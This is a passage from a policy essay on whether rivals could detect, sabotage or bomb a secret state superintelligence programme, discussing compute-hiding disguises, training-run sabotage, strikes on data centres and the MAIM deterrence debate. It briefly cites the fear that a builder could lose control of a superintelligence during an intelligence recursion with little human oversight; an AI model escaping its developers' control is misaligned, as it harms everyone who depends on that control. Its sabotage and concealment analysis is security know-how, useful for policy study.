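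But a good disguise could defeat all three methods at once. If the programme took over part of a commercial data centre, satellites would show a familiar building, sales records would show a familiar customer, and most people working there would have nothing to report. If there is a 25 per cent chance of a disguise this good, each method can still succeed 40 per cent of the time overall by succeeding 53 per cent of the time against poorer disguises, but the combined chance of detection falls to 67 per cent. If the chance of such a disguise is 50 per cent and each method still averages 40 per cent, the combined chance falls to 50 per cent.

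False alarms are the other difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. They also count 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some using as much as 500 megawatts. Suppose analysts check 1,000 large sites, one of which houses the secret programme, and each method wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. If the analysts investigate every site that any method flags, they will investigate about 59 sites wrongly and have a 78 per cent chance of including the secret one. If they investigate only sites that at least two methods flag, they will investigate only about one site wrongly, but their chance of including the secret one drops to 35 per cent.

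In 1998, American analysts wrongly suspected North Korea of building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. A country hiding an AI programme would probably not agree to such a visit.

### Smaller, scattered or in disguise

An aluminium smelter or steel mill has power lines, security fences and a legitimate reason to use a lot of electricity. Parshall calculates how much computing an American operator could hide behind the meter of such a site, assuming the host must use at least five times as much power as the chips. A training run of 10²⁷ floating-point operations over two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. About fifty industrial sites in the United States are large enough to hide it. By the same rule, a million-chip site drawing 1.5 gigawatts would need a host that used 7.5 gigawatts,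 but the largest aluminium smelters use two or three gigawatts.

A government could avoid this limit by closing a smelter and running chips on its power supply. Smelters and data centres both draw power steadily, so the electricity use would look normal. But the plant would stop shipping metal, and the government would have to install a lot of cooling equipment. This still seems the most promising disguise for a gigawatt of computing in one place. China produces more than half of the world's aluminium, so it has more smelters to choose from.

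Parshall's method works best for a government looking for secret computing in its own country, where it can see the electricity meters. A utility in British Columbia used grid and meter data to find cannabis farms that were stealing electricity. About 4,000 farms were doing this at the peak, each using roughly 20 to 40 kilowatts, and the utility cut the thefts by more than 80 per cent. A foreign spy agency has no such data unless it hacks the utility, and a government running a secret programme could make its utilities falsify their records.

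The programme could also divide its work among many smaller sites. Chips usually train a model in one place because they must exchange results constantly. Newer methods let each group of chips train its own copy of the model for a while before combining its changes with the others'. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which distributed training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, and warns that frontier training runs could become much harder to detect physically within a decade.

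Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁷ operations over two years could fit into 12 sites with 2,048 chips each. Each site would use 3.3 megawatts, which is within the range where Clymer's program failed. But a million chips would fill nearly 500 such sites, and every one would need electricians, technicians and an internet connection. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) lists chip tracking and whistleblowing programmes among the most effective countermeasures. Both work however small the buildings are, and whistleblowing probably works better the more people know the secret.

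Seawater would cool chips placed on the seabed, and Teague and colleagues think satellites would rarely detect the warmer water. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Fixing a network fault can mean unplugging a part or cleaning dust off a cable, which is hard to do in a sealed underwater capsule. The world also has only about 60 cable-laying ships, and people can track them. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and industrial disguises more likely.

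Better algorithms would make the facility easier to hide. Parshall estimates that algorithms are currently becoming three times as efficient each year. If that continued, in a little over four years the programme could use 10,000 chips, drawing about 15 megawatts, to do work that takes a million chips today. But its rivals would benefit from most of the same improvements and could apply them to far more chips. The secret programme would therefore be well behind unless it discovered much better methods and kept them to itself.

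The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a similar conclusion in 2026 when it studied how China might cheat on an agreement to monitor AI chips. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent (an 80 per cent range) of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The median estimate, before allowing for later detection, is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, out of a world total of over 100 million. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) reports the group's calculation that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The group admits to "substantial uncertainty", and a stolen breakthrough could make that time much shorter.

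### Open and closed countries

Americans who object to a data centre can read its permit application, attend the planning hearing and sue the developer. Foreign analysts can read the same documents remotely. The US government could avoid some of this disclosure by building on military land and classifying the paperwork. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth fighter for seven years before acknowledging it in November 1988. A gigawatt data centre would be harder to hide than an aircraft, however, because its cooling equipment is too large to fit inside a hangar.

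Newspapers and planning hearings would be less likely to expose a facility in China. Victor (2024), in *China's Thickening Information Fog*, says the country has been a "hard target" for American intelligence since 1949. According to later press reports, China killed or imprisoned around 20 CIA informants between 2010 and 2012, which crippled the agency's network there. But satellites can observe Chinese sites without Beijing's permission, and in November 2026 Epoch AI published a report on Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Chinese secrecy would therefore hide a programme's purpose and staff better than its buildings. An American programme's purpose, staff and buildings would all be more exposed, especially if Harris and Harris are right that Chinese spies are already inside the leading laboratories.

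### Knowing what happens inside

In November 2010 North Korean officials took the American physicist Siegfried Hecker into a building at Yongbyon and showed him about 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. American satellites had photographed Yongbyon for decades. Analysts knew where the building was, but nothing about its roof suggested that it held centrifuges.

AI data centres make this problem harder, because their innocent and alarming uses need the same equipment. A company can use its chips to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next, without changing anything a satellite could see. 404 Media quotes a warning on Epoch AI's website that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave analysts "in the dark about who uses it". A government could quietly take over half of a well-known commercial site, or build secret rooms there, a possibility that Baker (2023)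 considers in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking for implausible explanations, such as an AI company's claim to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations, but a government could avoid suspicion by choosing a more plausible explanation.

Parshall cites a 2026 study in which Kimpson, Baker and Graham distinguished training from ordinary use by the rhythm of a data centre's power draw. A spy with access to a data centre's power meter could therefore learn that the site was training a model, but not which model or whether it was any good.

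Knowing a site's size wouldn't tell a rival when the programme would succeed either. The rival could estimate how much computing the site can do. For example, a million H100s running for 100 days could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ operations, assuming the same speed and efficiency as Parshall. But nobody knows how much computing superintelligence requires, and the requirement changes whenever someone finds a better method. The CIA had a similar problem with the Soviet bomb. Its analysts knew about the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld and still expected a test in mid-1953.

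The most useful evidence would be test results, the researchers' private opinions of their latest model, and the code for any new method. A researcher might test a new method on a few hundred chips, too few for a satellite to pick out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that countries are obeying limits on AI research, but many of these would need the other country's cooperation. Without it, a rival would depend mainly on spies and hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to recognise the difficulty, since they count surveillance of rival AI projects among the "wicked problems" of deterrence, which have no clear or permanent solution.

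Spies also need time to get information out, and analysts need time to decide whether to believe it. This delay matters little while a site is under construction, but it would matter much more during an intelligence recursion. If AI systems made research ten times faster, then in the three months a report might take to reach the rival's leaders, the project would make as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years.

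## Could rivals disable it?

If a rival's spies found the site and its leaders believed them, the rival could respond in several ways, which Hendrycks and colleagues rank from easiest to hardest to hide. The options that are easier to hide would probably delay the programme by weeks or a few months. Physical destruction could delay it by a year or more, but only if the government running the programme had no other chips to use.

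### From spying to open conflict

Spying is the least aggressive step. An intelligence agency reads the developers' messages and learns what they are building and where the project is vulnerable. Spying alone doesn't delay the project, and the victim may never find out.

The next step is covert sabotage. Hackers or a blackmailed employee might spoil the training data, tamper with the model so that it performs poorly, or make the chips fail more often. Hendrycks and colleagues put the theft of model weights on the same step, although theft helps the thief catch up without slowing the leader. Catching up may be more useful to a rival than delaying the leader.

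The next step up is open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, followed by physical attacks on the same targets. The highest step is wider hostilities, in which a state attacks many data centres at once or threatens things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are "likely unnecessary", so they must expect hacking to achieve a great deal.

### Sabotage that looks like bad luck

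Training runs are hard to predict even when nobody interferes with them. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would help hide sabotage, because developers might blame a poor result on an ordinary mistake. They compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that secretly damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium-enrichment plant.

Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, probably because of the worm, and soon replaced them. According to later press reports, Obama administration officials thought the operation had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Sceptics thought the delay was much shorter, pointing out that Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Security researchers found the worm in June 2010, after it had spread well beyond Iran, and suspicion soon fell on the United States and Israel. Neither has officially admitted responsibility.

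Unlike a broken centrifuge, a damaged model can be restored, because developers save copies throughout its training. Developers are also used to hardware failures. Meta counted interruptions to its Llama 3 training run over 54 days, and the chips still spent more than 90 per cent of that time on useful training. If a saboteur had doubled the number of failures, and each had caused the same delay as before, the same work would have taken at most about 61 days.

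A hidden flaw could do more harm. Suppose hackers corrupt a 100-day training run on day 20, and the developers notice on day 80 that the model is worse than it should be. They spend 30 days finding the cause and then restart from the copy they saved on day 20, so they lose 90 days. If they had tested the model more often and noticed on day 30, they would have lost only 40 days.

The developers might also never find the cause. They could then abandon a good training method because they thought it didn't work, which could delay them for much longer. But the saboteur couldn't rely on this, and every further attempt would give the developers another chance to catch the hacker or insider.

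### When the backup goes too

On 17 June 2025, during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, hackers destroyed data at two large Iranian banks, Sepah and Pasargad. A manager at the software company that handled the emergency wrote that his team "tried the backup site—same story there", according to Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025). Online banking and cash machines were largely out of action for about a month. Iran International reported at the time that malware had also stopped Sepah from restoring its backups. A pro-Israel group called Predatory Sparrow claimed the attack on Sepah. Many analysts think the group works for the Israeli state, but nobody has publicly proved that it does.

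An AI programme should find it easier than a bank to recover its most valuable data. A bank's records change every second, so last week's copy is of limited use. The weights of a finished model don't change, and the programme could keep a copy on a drive never connected to a network. It would still lose its most recent experiments and would have to clean thousands of machines before it could trust them again. A month is a reasonable guess for that work, though the banks' experience is only a rough guide. If the attackers also wrecked cooling or electrical equipment, the delay could be as long as after a bombing.

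### Data centres in the Iran war

The best evidence on bombing comes from the Gulf. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began a new campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. These were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Banks, payment services and delivery apps across the region stopped working.

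The drones damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and water from fire suppression caused more damage. At the end of April neither the Emirati nor the Bahraini group of data centres could run customers' software, and Amazon expected repairs to take several more months (Tech Newsday, *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*, 2026). In mid-September Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in one of its three Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). The company was replacing equipment but gave no completion date.

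Bahrain doesn't clearly show how long repairs take, because Iran attacked again. In July its Revolutionary Guards claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure there. BTW Media pointed out that Amazon's Bahrain cloud region was already down and that nobody had confirmed the claim. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* then summarised a Bloomberg report that satellite images supported Iran's account of damage at two sites. Even in the Emirates, Amazon had little reason to hurry expensive hardware back within range of Iranian drones, whereas a government racing for superintelligence would try much harder to rebuild quickly.

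Most of Amazon's customers resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Those who had relied on separate data centres within one region had more trouble. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

The Jerusalem Post reported that a strike in Tehran the same month hit Bank Sepah's data centre a day after an apparent cyberattack had disrupted the bank's services. Online banking was down on both days, so outsiders can't tell how much of the disruption the strike caused.

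### Air defence and burial

Hendrycks and colleagues slightly overstate the threat when they write that nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course in flight. Since May 2023, Ukrainian crews have used American Patriot batteries to shoot down Kinzhal missiles, which Russia calls hypersonic, though they manoeuvre less than newer designs.

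Still, a defender of one valuable site has to stop nearly everything. If the defences have an 80 per cent chance of stopping each missile, independently of the others, they have only an 11 per cent chance of stopping a whole salvo of ten. The attacker may not need fast missiles. The drones that hit the Emirati data centres were slow and cheap. They could not reach an American desert from China, but distance does not fully protect a site. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones in lorries close to the runways of bases deep inside Russia, and used them to damage bombers there.

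Air defence would therefore force an attacker to use more weapons without making the site safe. It would also make the attack harder to deny. Small drones might leave some doubt about who sent them, but very few countries could fire a salvo of missiles at Nevada.

The other possibility is to bury the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and that the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. They give no source for either figure. A government serious about superintelligence could probably afford this, since Berg and Ho's Apollo-scale budget comes to $732 billion over three years. The delay is a bigger problem, because a site that would take 18 months to build above ground would take four and a half to seven and a half years below it, and the rival could sabotage the work throughout. The engineers would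 also have to design the cooling long before they knew which chips it had to cool. Hendrycks and colleagues think expansion would be prohibitively difficult if the programme later needed ten times as many chips.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the earlier paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that hardening a programme against attack takes time and effort away from competing. If they are right, a rival could gain some time just by making the programme's directors fear an attack.

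But the programme needn't bury everything. A former mine in western Norway already houses a commercial data centre, cooled with fjord water. A government could put 10,000 H100s in a similar place much sooner than a million. Ten thousand would be too few for the largest training runs, but they could keep the newest model running after an attack. Tom's Hardware reports in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* that the Emirates are considering underground data centres too. Any such site would still depend on power lines and cooling equipment at the surface, so an attacker could shut it down temporarily without reaching the chips. The owner would then have to replace the surface equipment, which is usually much cheaper than the chips.

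### Copies and spare chips

If a missile destroys a programme's million-chip data centre, the model trained there may still survive on a drive hundreds of kilometres away. Keeping such copies costs almost nothing, but each one gives spies another chance to steal the model. The programme could encrypt the copies and store the key elsewhere, though its staff would need access to the key after an attack.

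Chips are harder to replace than weights, but a million H100s would be only a small part of the American stock. If a rival destroyed the programme's only site, the president could try to use the Defense Production Act to redirect that much computing power from companies to the programme. Commercial data centres would thus serve as a reserve that the government would not have to fund in advance. Moving the programme there might take one to three months, because staff would have to load the weights, adapt the software and check the machines. These data centres would also be less secure than the original site, so a bombing could make later theft easier.

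This reserve would disappear if the government had already gathered all the country's chips into the programme. Even then, it could spread them over several sites. Suppose it trains a model on ten equal sites and loses three of them halfway through a 100-day run. If the others can take over, the remaining 50 days of work will take 71, a delay of three weeks. Ukraine is a partial precedent. RUSI notes that it kept expanding its digital public services despite Russian attacks, with the help of data centres abroad, but such services need far less communication between machines than a training run does. Spreading out the chips also would not protect against a software flaw that hackers had planted at every site.

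A Chinese programme would be more exposed, because China has far fewer chips. If Beijing put most of them in one place and lost them, it would have few left to continue the work, and American export controls would make it hard to buy more. Beijing would therefore have a stronger reason than Washington to spread its chips out from the start.

### What bombing did to nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel thought Iraq would use to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq never rebuilt it and still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in January 1991. Defenders of the raid take this as proof that it worked.

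Their critics doubt that Iraq could have used the reactor for a bomb while French engineers and international inspectors were there. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, found that the raid forced Iraq to take a slower technical route but also prompted Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. She thinks this programme was close to succeeding ten years later. There is therefore no agreed estimate of how many months the Osirak raid delayed Iraq. It probably slowed Iraq's route to a plutonium bomb but made Iraq more determined to find another route.

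That increase in effort would matter less if the state attacked was already spending as fast as it could on superintelligence, and more if the attack came early, when the target was still a modest research project. In both cases the state would probably hide and disperse its next project.

There is a better estimate of how much the attacks on Iran since 2025 delayed its nuclear programme. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026 that, before the strikes of June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running, and so added about six months to the time it would need to build a bomb.

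Two more months of war in 2026 did not change the estimate. The American attacks mainly targeted conventional forces, and few large nuclear targets remained that could be destroyed easily and safely. Iran also still seemed to have most of what it needed. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at about 440 kilograms, enough for nine or ten bombs after more enrichment. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of a scuba tank, and much of that is probably in tunnels.

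An AI programme's weights would be like that uranium: small, easy to move, and containing the results of most of the work. The chips are more like the enrichment plants. If an attacker destroyed the chips, the programme could still have its model and start using it again as soon as it found other hardware.

The six months, however, are the extra time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, and Iran denies wanting one. Its enemies have also attacked again. Iran has no known nuclear weapon nearly 18 months after the first strikes, but the damage from June 2025 is not the only reason.

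The attacks also made Iran harder to monitor. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A country that bombed a rival's AI site might similarly know less about the rival's next site.

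David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told Slattery and colleagues that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He was talking about Israel's killing of Iranian scientists, who had practical skills that others couldn't easily learn from documents. An AI programme might lose less know-how if its researchers were killed, because more and more of that know-how is in code and models. If a model can do AI research, a copy of its weights preserves many of the skills needed to build the next one.

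### How many months?

Nobody has tested any of this on a state AI programme. The ranges below are rough judgements based on the cases and calculations above, and each is for a single successful operation.

| Action | Delay if the programme has one site and no other chips | Delay if it has distant copies and can use other chips | Could the victim trace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | None | None | Often not |
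| Covert sabotage | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 3 months | Perhaps, after some time |
| Open cyberattack that wipes computers | 1 to 2 months | Up to 1 month | Probably, but without public proof |
| Physical destruction of the main site | 6 to 24 months | 1 to 3 months | Almost certainly |
| Threats against other assets | Until the government stops giving in | Until the government stops giving in | Yes, since a threat needs a known sender |

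The range for physical destruction is wide because there is little evidence. Amazon's damaged sites were out of service for more than six months, and building one of the largest sites on empty land takes a little under two years. A government might recover faster by putting new chips in an existing building, if it could get them.

The usefulness of a delay depends on the size of the lead. If the programme is six months ahead, a three-month delay halves the lead but leaves the attacker behind. A 12-month delay would put the attacker six months ahead, unless the attacker's own data centres were damaged in return. During an intelligence recursion that made research ten times faster, even a one-month delay would lose the programme ten months of progress at the old pace. But if the programme had already copied its best model to other sites, it could carry on there with fewer chips.

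One successful attack would probably delay a well-prepared American programme by one to three months. It might delay a programme that had put all its chips in one place by a year. A rival that wanted a longer delay would have to keep finding the new sites and attacking them.

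## Would rivals attack?

If China or the United States bombed the other's AI programme in peacetime, that would be a preventive attack, meaning one intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Such attacks are puzzling because war harms both sides. If two governments can foresee roughly how a war would end, both should do better by agreeing to that outcome without fighting.

### Why a declining state might fight now

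In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell gave the standard explanation of why a state might attack a rival that is growing stronger. The rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is strong. The other state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

In a simple example, two states divide something worth 100 a year for two years. If they fight in the first year, the winner takes everything for both years, and each side loses 10 from the fighting. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning in the first year but only a 10 per cent chance in the second.

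Fighting now is worth 130 to the declining state (70 per cent of 200, minus 10). If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole 100 in the first year. In the second year the rising state could get 80 by fighting (90 per cent of 100, minus 10), so it will leave the declining state no more than 20. Waiting is therefore worth at most 120, so the declining state fights.

Both states would be better off if the rising state could commit to giving the declining state slightly more than 65 a year. Over the two years, the declining state would get more than the 130 it expects from war, and the rising state would keep nearly 70, rather than the 50 it expects from fighting. But the declining state knows that the rising state would have no reason to hand over 65 in the second year.

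Whether the declining state attacks depends on how much power shifts before the two sides can bargain again. If its chance of winning fell only to 40 per cent, waiting could be worth 150 and it would have no reason to fight. In this example, it fights only if its chance falls below 20 per cent within the year. More generally, a state may fight if the power it is about to lose is worth more than the cost of war and anything its rival can offer today.

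Superintelligence could be an extreme case of a shift in power, because believers expect it to happen within months. The country building it would be the rising state, even if it was already the stronger one. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. The president might mean it, but his successors could change their minds, and by then Russia could do nothing about it.

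### When would an attack pay?

Powell's states know their chances, whereas a government looking at a rival's AI programme would have to guess. A simple test shows which guesses matter. An attack pays if

(chance it works) × (chance the project would otherwise bring dominance) × (loss if it does) > expected cost, including escalation.

Suppose an attack has a 50 per cent chance of working, and the attacker puts its loss from being dominated at 100 and its expected loss from attacking at 20. Attacking then prevents an expected loss of 50 times the chance of dominance, so it is worthwhile only if the attacker puts that chance above 40 per cent.

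| Assumptions | Chance of dominance needed |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent chance of working, loss of 100, cost of 20 | Above 40 per cent |
| The same, but a 25 per cent chance of working | Above 80 per cent |
| The same, but a 20 per cent chance of working | The attack never pays |
| The same as the first row, but a cost of 40 | Above 80 per cent |
| The same as the first row, but a loss of 300 | Above 13 per cent |

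An attack that only delays a programme may not prevent dominance. One successful attack would probably delay a well-prepared American programme by only one to three months, so a 50 per cent chance of preventing dominance is a generous estimate unless the rival is close behind or can keep attacking. That estimate is more plausible for an attack on a Chinese programme with most of its chips in one place.

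The expected harm to the attacker is even harder to estimate, because no intelligence agency can tell its government whether the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent or 4. Suppose a nuclear war would be ten times as bad as being dominated, and so counts as 1,000. If an attack does 10 in other harm and carries a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, its expected harm is 20, as in the first row. At a 4 per cent risk the expected harm is 50, and attacking is not worthwhile even if dominance is otherwise certain.

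A rival also has ways to avoid being dominated without attacking. Chinese models that the public can download are about three months behind the best American ones on some measures, so China might reasonably hope to catch up. Russia has much less chance of doing so. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

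### The case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers would judge an attack worthwhile and can all foresee this. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In it, rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and a state that expects this will hesitate to make one. They argue that the great powers are already in this position, because all of them could damage a rival's data centres and none would let a rival become unstoppable.

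Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a builder with no hostile intent could still lose control of its superintelligence, which could then threaten every country. They think the danger is greatest during an intelligence recursion, because people would be overseeing so little of the work. They say even the builder's allies would have good reason to worry.

This second fear makes an attack look more attractive. Suppose a rival puts the chance of dominance at 30 per cent, which is below the 40 per cent threshold in the first row of the table. If it also sees a 20 per cent chance that the builder loses control, and thinks this would be equally bad, the total is 50 per cent and an attack is worthwhile. But the attacker must also stop its own project, or the danger of losing control will remain. A government that worried mostly about China or America building advanced AI first might not see its own project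 as dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman similarly argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a state racing to superintelligence runs a serious risk of great-power war unless its adversaries don't know how important superintelligence is, don't know about the project, or think they can win. A large project would be hard to hide, and Chinese leaders are unlikely to overlook the importance of superintelligence for long. The American companies' best protection at present is therefore probably the Chinese leaders' belief that they can still win, which they would lose if an American state programme pulled far ahead.

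To make this standoff safer, Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that states discuss what would lead them to attack, begin any attack with mild sabotage, keep data centres away from cities, and let each other see more of their AI work. States would also avoid hardening their AI sites in ways that a rival might take for preparation to break out.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after a first strike. Under MAIM, however, a government attacks before the other side has used a weapon. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks this reverses the logic of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

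Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the nuclear parallel was only a teaching aid, and that a better comparison is the American campaign to stop Iran from getting a bomb. That comparison is fairer but discouraging, because Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and its enemies have had to attack it more than once.

### What would set off an attack?

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no red line as clear as a nuclear strike. If an American programme improved its models a little each month, China would have to decide at what point the improvements had gone too far.

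Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at the intelligence recursion, when thousands of AI systems do AI research without human researchers. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could possibly react. (MIRI, the research institute that published the essay, wants to stop the development of superintelligence.) A model that gets better at programming generally also gets better at AI research, and better tools can give it further abilities after training. A laboratory could also automate everything else but keep one employee to approve each experiment, and then say it had not crossed the line.

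Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A rival can see both, but this line would also cover data centres used for ordinary business, and companies have already built several of the largest.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat doesn't need a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how severe it would have to be, but nobody has taken down the American power grid. In a later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney adds that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably send more jets if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

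Vague threats worked in these examples, but the forbidden acts are easy to avoid, since Russia can keep its jets at home. An AI company, by contrast, must keep improving its models and automating its research to stay in business, so it will keep moving towards any vague limit a foreign government sets on that work.

### Would there be time?

Abecassis also thinks that a recursion might produce a decisive advantage before anyone abroad could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say this worry concerns a recursion lasting days to weeks, while most projections give months to years. If spies and analysts took three months to convince their leaders that a recursion had begun, one lasting a year would leave nine months to negotiate or prepare an attack, but one lasting six weeks would already be over.

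Delaney notes that if the recursion instead took several years, a rival could probably copy each advance in time, and neither side would gain enough of a lead to justify a war. The danger of an attack is greatest at intermediate speeds, when a rival has time to notice the work but not to keep up.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across different fields. He says most reports find that Chinese experts don't expect China to find itself suddenly at a great disadvantage. If he is right about what Chinese experts expect, China's leaders would consider dominance unlikely, and the test would favour not attacking. They could change their minds quickly if an American laboratory announced recursive self-improvement in its AI.

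Researchers disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows what anyone else can do, and that a fast and open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that speed makes everyone cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which a secret state programme would remove.

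### What would the attacker know?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold says he thinks poor information is MAIM's critical weakness. Governments can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 surprised American officials. Arnold adds that watching a rival requires spies, and that the rival can't tell whether they are there to monitor its work or steal it.

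He describes two errors American officials might make. They might see China buying chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. Or they might fail to notice a new method and do nothing until China was too far ahead. Knowing this, each side might strike first for fear that the other was about to.

Even a good warning would often be a weak reason to attack. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has begun a recursion. Analysts would detect 80 per cent of real recursions, but would also raise the alarm in 10 per cent of cases where none had begun. An alarm would then mean a 47 per cent chance that a recursion had begun. If a recursion has a 60 per cent chance of leading to dominance, the chance that the rival will become dominant is 28 per cent, well below the 40 per cent needed to justify an attack. A country using these numbers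 should wait for better evidence, though its leaders might not wait if they feared that the evidence would come too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this, but point out that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose that states use the threat of sabotage to get each other to allow more inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government has to know what its rival is doing before it can credibly threaten to attack over it. A general threat might still work if the rival preferred inspections to a long campaign of sabotage, but a state with a secret programme and a large lead would have the least reason to agree to them.

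### Would the threat stop anyone?

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr replied to Hendrycks and colleagues within weeks. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), they argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. The state may therefore think it has little to lose by continuing the programme.

By a rough calculation, a government that values dominance at 100 and would waste 10 on a failed attempt should go ahead unless it thinks the chance of being stopped is above 90 per cent. Few means of sabotage are nearly that reliable. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises he knows, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but he hadn't yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development.

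A rival could threaten greater harm by targeting something besides the programme, such as a naval base or an electricity network. Abecassis calls this deterrence by punishment, whereas deterrence by denial only makes the project likely to fail. Punishment would be much more frightening, but also much more likely to start a general war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to continue. Mild sabotage would show that government its rivals were serious, and might persuade it to choose less risky methods. If it continued anyway, its rivals would know what kind of government they were facing.

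They also write that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. This is right if the aim is only to slow the programme, but it is harder to square with their hope that early sabotage will act as a warning. A developer who blames a failed training run on bad data hasn't been warned, and one who can't tell whether China or Russia did it doesn't know whom to negotiate with.

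Wildeford and Delaney think that fear of escalation might stop the attacker instead. They cite the 2018 US nuclear policy, under which the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat to argue that vague warnings work. But if vague warnings do work, this one should also discourage China from launching a large cyberattack on American data centres.

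Nuclear weapons have not prevented every direct attack between countries that have them. In May 2025, India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases and then agreed to a ceasefire after four days. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026 also weakened Wildeford and Delaney's premise that firing missiles at data centres is unacceptable. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, and it struck during an existing war. No nuclear power has openly bombed another's AI sites.

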